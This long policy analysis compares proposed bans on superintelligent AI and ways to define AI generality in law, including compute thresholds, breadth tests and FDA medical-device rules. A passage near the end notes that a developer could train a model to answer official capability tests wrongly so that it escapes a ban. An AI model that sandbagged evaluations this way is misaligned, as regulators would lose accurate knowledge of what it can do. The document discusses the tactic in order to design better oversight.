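*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills in both the US and the UK sought a ban. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a full draft of the British version. Section numbers here refer to that draft, because a campaign group's wording often changes before a bill reaches Parliament.

Section 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome, evade or sideline the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how the system compares with human intelligence or how broad its abilities are. This favours medical AI and disadvantages security AI, because a model that outperformed every doctor and scientist would be legal if it posed no such threat, while a narrow cyberweapon could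 count as a superintelligence.

As in the American bill, the precursors extend the draft's reach. Section 5 requires ministers to specify four "precursor skills":

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". Under section 5(4), a system still counts as independent if a person's involvement is nominal, if the person only supplies resources or follows the system's instructions, or if the person otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps.

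The independence test suits scientific tools much better than the American list does. A researcher who chooses a target, prompts Evo 2, sifts the results and decides which sequences to make is directing the work, so Evo 2 probably lacks the skill. A prosecutor could still argue that designing the sequence is the important step and that no human controls it. An agent that ran Evo 2 unaided and ordered the DNA from a laboratory might have the skill, even though all the biology came from the specialised model. The test is less helpful for the doctor's chatbot, because it depends on what the system could do with a human only nominally in charge, not on how carefully a particular doctor supervises it.

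Section 7 makes it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to help others do so. Help includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Section 7(3) removes the obvious medical defence, because a person charged with the intentional offence can't plead that the work was meant to produce benefits "of any kind", or that it was an adjunct to other research.

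If someone improved a precursor skill by accident, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a skill, but prosecutors would still need to show that the researcher gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. Section 22 adds a defence for individuals who did not intend the offence, could not reasonably have known of it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

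The draft is much stricter about improving AI than about using it. Section 9 bans deploying or operating a superintelligence, but no section bans the use of a weaker system just because it has a precursor skill. The offences also apply only to activities carried out in the UK, so a British doctor could keep using a chatbot trained in California.

Under section 29, the Home Secretary could still order a system's developer or operator to stop using it for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. The minister would have to consider the effect on lawful activities and whether milder measures would be enough. A hospital could use those conditions to argue for keeping a model running, but it would have no right to an exemption.

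Section 13 comes closest to separating specialised AI from general AI. Ministers would have to make developers filter training data and avoid rewarding models for precursor skills, while keeping the burden in proportion to the risk. A company that trains a network on mammograms is very unlikely to produce a model that can hack, so it should have to do almost nothing. The makers of general models would have to do far more, because the precautions also cover abilities that carry over into precursor skills. Programming is a likely example, since much of the knowledge needed to repair software also helps in breaking it. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for thinking the precautions adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review them at least every six months.

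Sections 11 and 16 of the draft clearly bind the Crown, so government bodies must obey the same prohibitions as everyone else. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could not build a better autonomous hacking agent, even to test the government's own networks.

### The draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China hold back superintelligence until someone could develop it safely. MIRI accepts that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

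The draft controls training more than use, mainly through limits on computation. Developers could freely train models with less than 10²² FLOP. Above that, they would have to report a training run in advance and accept supervision. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model would be capped separately at 10²³ FLOP. The draft also relies on a whitelist of techniques, so a medical developer might need approval for a novel method even for a modest model.

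These limits are low enough to affect specialised scientific models. AlphaFold's training compute is close to the reporting threshold. Evo 2 used more than twice the maximum, so the Arc Institute would not be allowed to retrain it from scratch.

Article IV(4) allows the agreement's technical body to exempt particular fields, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exemption could permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption in favour of allowing a smaller one. This is the most direct provision in any of the three texts for keeping the promise about medicine.

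It is also only a power to grant exemptions, so medical developers would have to wait for officials to use it. Those officials would have to decide, for example, whether Evo 2 is medical technology, since it can also be used for farm animals. General models would be a bigger problem. If the technical body accepted that a model was medical because doctors would use it, every leading developer could apply, and the exempted models would still be general.

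### The four test cases under each text

The table has two entries for the tumour-detection device because the result can depend on how its maker built it. "Clearly" marks a result that follows from the text or the published account of it. A court or regulator would have to decide the rest. The American column assumes that the bill has no exemptions its sponsors haven't mentioned.

| | US bill | UK draft | International draft |
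|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-detection device trained only on scans | Clearly allowed, unless it keeps modifying itself | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed below 10²² FLOP |
| Tumour-detection device built on a general model | Depends on whether the general model's abilities and training compute count | Clearly allowed if the extra training improves no precursor skill | Allowed with an existing model and little extra training |
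| Biological design model | Outside the pause at present; may be illegal if it gives "uplift" to weapons design | Probably allowed while scientists direct the work | A new Evo 2 is clearly banned without an exemption |
| General chatbot used by a doctor | Probably illegal if the model can hack or automate AI research; successors above 10²⁵ FLOP clearly paused | Use allowed unless the system threatens the state; improving the model is risky | Existing model can stay; a successor above 10²⁴ FLOP is clearly banned without an exemption |
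| General agent that finds software flaws | Clearly illegal if it can hack | Use may be allowed; deliberately improving its ability to break in is clearly an offence | Existing agent can stay; a successor above 10²⁴ FLOP is clearly banned, and security is not a named exemption |

Several of the uncertain results for the chatbot depend on the meaning of "system". A company can put filters around a model so that the version for doctors refuses to write attack software. If the system is the filtered product, the medical version could be legal even if the version for programmers was not. If the system is the model, either both versions are legal or both are banned. The American list refers to the "capacity" to automate research, which suggests that the system is the model, because a filter can block an ability without removing it. A sympathetic judge could still decide that the system is the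 filtered product.

The treatment of the security agent depends largely on whether it only finds flaws or can also exploit them. An agent that reads source code and reports a likely mistake has not broken into anything. But agents often confirm a flaw by exploiting it, which saves engineers from chasing false alarms, and an agent that can do this can also break into a stranger's computer. The owner's permission would make a particular test lawful under ordinary computer-misuse law, but the American and British texts restrict what an agent is capable of, which permission would not change.

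The three proposals would affect defenders differently. Under the American bill, a bank could not possess such an agent, even to test its own network. Under the British draft, the bank could keep its agent, but nobody in Britain could train it to break in more effectively, so it would gradually fall behind the agents of foreign attackers. An agent strong enough to disable police or military networks might also meet the British draft's definition of superintelligence, and operating it would then be a crime. The international draft might let developers improve the software around an existing model, because that needs no training, but its separate limits on dangerous research could stop some of this work.

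### A ban on self-improving AI alone

Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In early November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. The bill was still only an idea at that stage. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

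The effect on medicine would depend on whether the shorter bill banned an ability or an activity. A ban on every model that can automate AI research would probably cover the doctor's chatbot, because the same model may write research code for its maker. A ban on using AI to automate that research would not cover the chatbot or the other test cases. Under the second ban, medical and security tools built on general models would improve more slowly, but nobody would have to stop using them.

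Section 14 of ControlAI's draft already makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research and development, with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence. Section 6 applies this to AI systems that shape the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person's approval before each important stage. The ban could cover a specialised program, since section 6 includes the design of AI chips, but engineers could stay within the law by approving each of these stages themselves.

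This approach is harder to enforce. An inspector can test what a released model can do, but has to see inside a company to learn what its staff are using the model for. The surprise inspections and whistle-blower protections in ControlAI's draft therefore matter much more for this offence than they would for a simple ban on selling dangerous models.

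## Can a law define generality, in words or in computing power?

A ban on superintelligence that exempts specialised AI needs a legal test of which systems are general. The European Union and several American states already have such tests, but they use them to decide who must document, evaluate and report on a model, not what to ban. Their definitions cover chatbots and exclude chess programs, but it is unclear whether they cover biological design models. A threshold for training compute would be more precise, but Evo 2, a biological model, used more compute than some general-purpose models and less than others, so no threshold separates it from all of them.

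*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 52 definitions of general-purpose AI across 17 jurisdictions, and finds that 58% of the instruments in its sample regulate such AI without defining it. Most of the definitions describe what a model produces, and few capture breadth, which distinguishes a general model from a narrow one.

### The European definition

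Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The definition includes self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, as a typical feature but doesn't require it.

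According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that releases such a model in the EU must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the company must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

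The Act does not define "significant generality" or explain how to count tasks. While legislators were negotiating it, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four ways to decide whether a system is general: how many distinct tasks it can do, how well it does them, how well it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops abilities nobody trained it for. Evo 2 looks general on the last two. Its makers trained it to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, but it can also judge whether a mutation is harmful. Counting its tasks raises the same problem as counting AlphaFold 2's.

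The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, but a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows no change to the definition in Article 3(63). That definition began to matter in practice when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, with questions about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

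### The Commission's indicator

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a two-part indicator that is easier to apply than "significant generality". A model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can either generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose an indicator because it decided that it could not list every ability a general model must have.

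The compute part roughly measures scale, since developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights) on a large amount of data. The output part roughly measures breadth. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

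The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP with no output test. The Commission raised it tenfold after a public consultation, because the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups doing research. Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

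The indicator is only a presumption. A model that satisfies both parts is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and a model that fails the indicator can still be general-purpose if it is broad enough. To illustrate the first exception, the Commission gives examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that would fall outside the rules:

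- a model that transcribes speech, or reads text aloud
- a model that sharpens images or fills in damaged parts of them
- a model that plays chess or video games
- a model that simulates the weather or other physical systems
- a model that writes music to a user's lyrics

This list is the closest thing in European law to an exemption for specialised AI, and it works well in easy cases. The rules would not cover a dictation program for doctors, however much computing power its maker used. Nor would they cover a tumour-detection device trained only on scans, even if it wrote its findings in sentences, because it would still perform only one task.

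The exceptions mean that someone still has to decide whether a set of tasks is narrow, which is the question the indicator was supposed to avoid. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and that each model needs its own assessment. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Where the European wording leaves biology

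Biological design models are the hardest case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* favours regulating ESM3 in Europe but concludes that Europe does not meaningfully do so at present. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, describe its function and design new proteins, and other software can use its output. But ESM3 neither takes instructions nor gives answers in human language, and it closely matches the Commission's example of a model for "physical systems".

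The Act is less clear than the guidelines. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) treats any model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, exceeds that size threshold. Another recital lists help with biological weapons among the systemic risks, and an annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output that officials should consider. Yet the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. A specialised model could therefore pose the dangers legislators had in mind without being covered by the rules on systemic risk.

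The paper suggests four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act. It could revise the guidelines so that a model counts as general if it does many different tasks within one field. Legislators could amend the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on generality. Or the EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its export controls.

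The first two remedies would be quick, because the Commission could adopt them on its own, but they would make the word "general" much less useful. If breadth within biology were enough to make a model general, a chemistry or climate model might be general too, and a ban that exempted specialised AI would no longer protect the protein models that campaigners praise. Separating risk from generality would take longer but would be more honest, because officials could regulate a dangerous specialised model without calling it general.

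The output test also makes the result depend on a model's interface. Suppose a company attached a chat window to Evo 2 and trained the combined model to answer questions about genomes in English. The combined model would satisfy both parts of the Commission's indicator, and the company would have to argue that it fell under the exception for narrow models, even if its ability to design a virus had not changed.

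### Companies that build on a general model

Under European law, a company that builds a tumour-detection device on someone else's general model is unlikely to take on a model provider's duties. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a company modifying a model takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-4o, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times what the Arc Institute used to train Evo 2 from scratch. No maker of medical devices is likely to use nearly that much, and one that passed the threshold would only have to document its own changes.

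The original developer gets no such relief. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI fine-tuned one of its general models for hospitals, the hospital version would not count as a new, narrower model. Adding filters would not change the classification either, because a developer may argue that its model lacks the abilities that create systemic risk, but not that it has made those abilities safe. The Commission would therefore classify the doctor's chatbot by what the underlying model can do. The American bill to ban superintelligence is also more naturally read this way.

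The same EU amendments contain a prohibition that doesn't require a definition of generality. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a company can't sell a system made for that purpose. It also can't sell one that can foreseeably produce such images without significant modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban therefore covers a narrow "nudifier" app but not a general image generator with such safeguards.

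Legislators could write a ban on hacking or weapons design in the same way, and a doctor could then keep using a chatbot with strong safeguards. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "reasonable". A safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts might be acceptable for fake images, even though each failure is terrible for the victim, but not for the design of a pandemic virus.

### American definitions

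California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, uses both generality and computing power to define the models it covers. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

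This arrangement protects specialised AI better than a threshold alone, because the law covers only models that are both broad and large. A successor to Evo 2 could exceed 10²⁶ operations and remain outside the law, unless a court regarded all the genomes on Earth as a "broad data set". The phrase "designed for" also makes the developer's intention relevant. A company might claim that it designed a very capable model only for medicine, but that claim would be hard to defend if the model could also write software.

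The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, covered any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, whether or not it was general. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). New York's law has since moved much closer to California's. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical.

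A federal version of SB 53 could follow. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from that law, as Bullock notes. It would require developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans, report incidents and submit to regular audits. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". That bar would cover every model, however narrow, and not just the frontier models subject to the federal duties. A state could therefore be unable to enforce safety rules for training biological design models, even if the federal law did not cover those models.

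*Senate Bill 2604* (2025) is the only American text among these that explicitly contrasts general AI with narrow AI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2025, and it would have had the Defense Department set up a steering committee on AGI. It defines AGI as AI with the potential to equal or surpass people at most kinds of mental work, and calls it "distinct from narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains". The bill did not pass as a separate law, but Congress created a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year.

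The definition in the Rounds bill would be risky to use in a ban. It classifies general systems by their potential and narrow ones by their design, so a single product can meet both descriptions. A tumour-detection device built on a general model has a specific task in a defined domain, but the model inside it may have the potential to do much else. Rounds did not need to resolve this overlap because his definition only set the subject of a committee's studies, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would need to.

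### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is attractive as a legal threshold because it is a single number that a developer knows in advance. More parameters and more training data both tend to make a model more capable, and compute rises in proportion to each. A company has to reserve the chips before training starts, so it can tell a regulator what it is about to build before there is a finished model to test. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

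A simple formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of DNA. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a neural network on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

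Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and the Arc Institute trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the figure Evo 2's makers report. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 general-purpose language model, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the specialised model therefore took about seven times as much computing as training the general one.

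| | GPT-3 (3.2 × 10²³) | Evo 2 (2.2 × 10²⁴) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵) | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicator of a general-purpose model, 10²³ | Above | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, 10²⁵ | Below | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| California's "frontier model", 10²⁶ | Below | Below | Below | Below | Above |

Any threshold low enough to cover GPT-3 also covers Evo 2. A threshold that covered DeepSeek-V3 but not Evo 2 would have to fall in the narrow gap between them, and the next biological model might close that gap. The high thresholds exclude all of today's well-known biological models, but they also exclude many general ones. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which covers more general models but also covers Evo 2.

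The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula should use the smaller number, because the unused parameters add no computation. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

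*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* seems to contain an error of this kind. It gives a figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, but the formula gives only 6.5 × 10²¹. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, meets neither the compute nor the language part of the Commission's indicator, and removing the language requirement alone would not bring it under the rules.

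Compute thresholds also differ between countries. South Korea's is higher than the EU's, so a model that falls between the two is classed as a systemic risk in the EU but is outside the equivalent class in Korea, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out. This difference is tolerable when crossing a threshold only means more paperwork. An international ban would need a single threshold, or developers would train their models wherever the limit was highest.

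### How a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold corresponds to a given level of capability only when legislators choose it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, through better data, designs and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and did better on standard tests with about a sixth as much computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. Under the EU's rules, GPT-4 is above the systemic-risk threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it despite being more capable.

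Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the trend continued, performance that required 10²⁵ FLOP then would require only about 4 × 10²³ by December 2026. Even if the compute needed halved only every 14 months, it would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

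Both figures are below the computing power Evo 2 used. A legislature that lowered its threshold to keep up with better algorithms would therefore soon cover specialised models that the original threshold did not. It could avoid this by adding a test of breadth, as California did, but the law would then depend on a verbal definition again.

A second source of error is the computing that a model uses after training. Developers now train models to reason through a problem at length, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU's threshold may then miss the real source of their capabilities, unless regulators stretch the phrase "used for its training" quite far. The Act partly meets this objection, because a recital counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data along with the main training run, but it does not count the computing a model uses to produce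 each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that the EU threshold does not address this kind of computing, and that even the most detailed technical defence of training thresholds leaves it as an open problem.

The operator of the agent that finds software flaws could give it a hundred times as much computing power for each target. The agent would probably find more flaws, but its legal class would stay the same.

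Both Europe and California have ways to update their computing-power thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold by secondary legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

But regulators would have to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. They should raise it as the leading models grow if the aim is to supervise those models, and lower it if the aim is to prevent a fixed level of danger. The EU has mostly chosen to supervise the leading models, since the European Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as a moving standard. That is sensible for sharing out regulatory work but would be a poor basis for a ban, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous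 when a better model appears.

### The American threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had stricter reporting rules for specialised biological models than for general ones, the reverse of what campaigners now promise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

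Setting a lower limit based on the type of training data was a reasonable way to handle dual use without defining generality, because data type is much easier to check than breadth. Within months, Epoch AI found that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B was already at about six times the lower limit. Evo 2 would have been at more than 20 times the limit. Reporting it would have been a modest burden for the Arc Institute, and officials would have learned about the model before its release.

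The word "primarily" was the weak point. A developer could have qualified for the higher limit by mixing DNA sequences with a larger quantity of scientific papers. The resulting model might have been better at designing viruses, since it would also have been trained on research about them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening orders for synthetic DNA, but set no compute limit for the models that design it. In 2026 the White House returned to overseeing models. Bullock describes an executive order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release. A biological design model has no such abilities, so the programme would have no reason to examine it.

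### Testing for breadth

Regulators could also measure generality directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked out a method for the European Commission. They began with 14 cognitive abilities drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, and chose the four most relevant to general-purpose models:

- attention and search
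- understanding and expressing ideas
- forming concepts and learning from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Ordinary exam scores measure these abilities poorly, because exams differ in difficulty and most questions require several abilities at once. Burden and colleagues therefore rate each question by how much of each ability it requires. They recommend a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing tests, which a language model rated by following detailed instructions. To measure a model's reasoning, for example, an evaluator takes questions at each level of demand for reasoning and discards those that require more of another ability than of reasoning. The model's score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

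The ratings also help to predict performance on new tasks. Given one question that a model will answer correctly and one that it won't, a predictor based on the ratings identifies which is which at least 85% of the time. This matters for a legal test because a regulator cares about what a model can do in general, not its score on a particular exam.

The method would probably sort the four test cases correctly. The doctor's chatbot and the security agent would do well in all four areas. A tumour-detection device trained on scans would fail because it can't express an argument in any form. Evo 2 should fail too, because it can't follow a story or solve a logic puzzle, even though it is broad within biology. For a device built on a general model, the test would show how much of the original breadth had survived the fine-tuning, which a regulator couldn't learn from the maker's description or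 the training compute.

Burden and colleagues leave some important choices to policymakers. They suggest setting the scale by human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. This becomes impractical at the top of the scale, where an evaluator would have to test around 100,000 people to find one who succeeds. Burden and colleagues also do not set a passing score or specify how to combine the four results.

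The method of combining a model's scores in different areas could decide whether it is legally general. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in three areas but only level 1 in the fourth, and the law treats an average of 3 or more as general. The model is general under the ordinary average, which is 3.25. It is narrow under the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results and is about 2.8, and under the harmonic mean, which penalises them more and is about 2.3. With either of those two means, a developer could escape a ban by making an otherwise powerful model weak in one area.

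Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* measures how advanced a model is instead of how broad it is. It uses principal components analysis, which reduces scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying ones, to identify the models with the most advanced capabilities. A regulator enforcing a ban on superintelligence would need to measure both, because a model can be superhuman in a narrow field or mediocre across many.

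The Commission chose compute because small companies can calculate it easily, but in its guidelines it keeps the option of using benchmarks later. A law could also combine the two methods, so that a training run above a certain size would trigger an official test, and the result would decide the model's legal class. A large specialised model would then face a delay and some expense but no ban.

This would work only if the test measured what a model can really do. A ban on general systems would give companies a reason to want low scores, and a developer could train a model to give wrong answers to anything that looked like an official question. Evaluators would therefore need access to the model's weights so they could fine-tune it and see whether the missing abilities came back.

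## What does medical law do with a general-purpose model?

Medical regulators classify an AI system mainly by its intended purpose, the use its maker states for it, rather than by how general it is. A tumour-detection device therefore needs official approval however specialised it is, while a general chatbot that gives similar advice usually needs none, because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis. If legislators used the same definition of "medical AI" in an exemption from a ban, the exemption would cover the device but not the chatbot.

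### A tumour detector and the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Federal law defines a device by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease, so software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current official guidance, lists four conditions for the exclusion, and a program must meet all of them:

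- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without directing or replacing that person's judgement
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software

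Suppose a company makes software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software fails the first condition because it analyses images, and its stated purpose is diagnostic, so it is a device. The company would usually apply for clearance by the "510(k)" route, by showing that the software is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. If the FDA agrees, the company can sell the software for the stated purpose. Clearance does not prove that patients benefit. According to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), the FDA has authorised almost 1,400 AI-enabled devices, and makers validated nearly all of them only on accuracy or other indirect measures.

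These steps are the same whether the company trained a small network on scans or fine-tuned a general model. The FDA has noticed that its records don't easily distinguish the two. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, such as large language models.

### Why a chatbot can give similar advice without approval

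OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask it to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says it supports medical care and is not for diagnosis or treatment. That description may be enough to keep it outside the definition of a medical device.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from Harvard's health-law centre, the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that a maker's advertising shouldn't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can also consider other evidence of intent, including the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about its actual use. People will obviously ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough. If OpenAI chooses not to build in safeguards against this, the paper reasons, that design choice is evidence that OpenAI intends the use.

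The last step is the weak one, because a company can fail to prevent a use without intending it. Search engines don't stop people from looking up symptoms either. But the argument is stronger against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built ChatGPT Health specifically to work with medical records.

The FDA has less authority over the doctor's chatbot, because its maker sells it for general assistance and the FDA regulates products, not how doctors practise. Even a company that sold a chatbot specifically to doctors could try to meet the exclusion's four conditions. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so it would not apply if the company sold the same chatbot to patients as a source of treatment advice. The same model giving the same answer could therefore be a device when sold to patients but not when sold to doctors.

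A language model probably cannot meet the fourth condition at all. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, points out that a model's answer comes from internal probabilities that no doctor can inspect. If the doctor asks for reasons, the model generates an explanation that may not match how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. A doctor could still check the recommendation against a clinical guideline, which is roughly what the FDA has in mind, but that takes time, and the doctor may not do it.

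According to a figure cited in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, 72% of physicians used AI in practice in 2026, much of it through consumer products that no regulator has approved as medical devices.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on "general wellness" products on 6 January 2026, then reissued the decision support guidance with a small correction on 29 January. The commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

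The main change for decision support concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA still interprets the third condition as requiring a range of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules. It gives examples to illustrate the limits of this policy.

| Software for health professionals | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA continues to oversee it as a device |
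|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event within 24 hours |
| Radiology | Drafts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce those findings |
| Infection | Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Back pain | Recommends a course of care for chronic pain | Does so for pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment |

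The radiology example matters most for general models because a model that accepts both text and images could do either job, and the legal result would change when the radiologist uploaded the scan along with the report. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute describes two of the newly permitted uses as a reversal of the FDA's 2022 position. Consultants at Innolitics, who help companies apply to the FDA, think commentators have exaggerated the change. Their *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) describes most of it as tighter definitions and extra examples.

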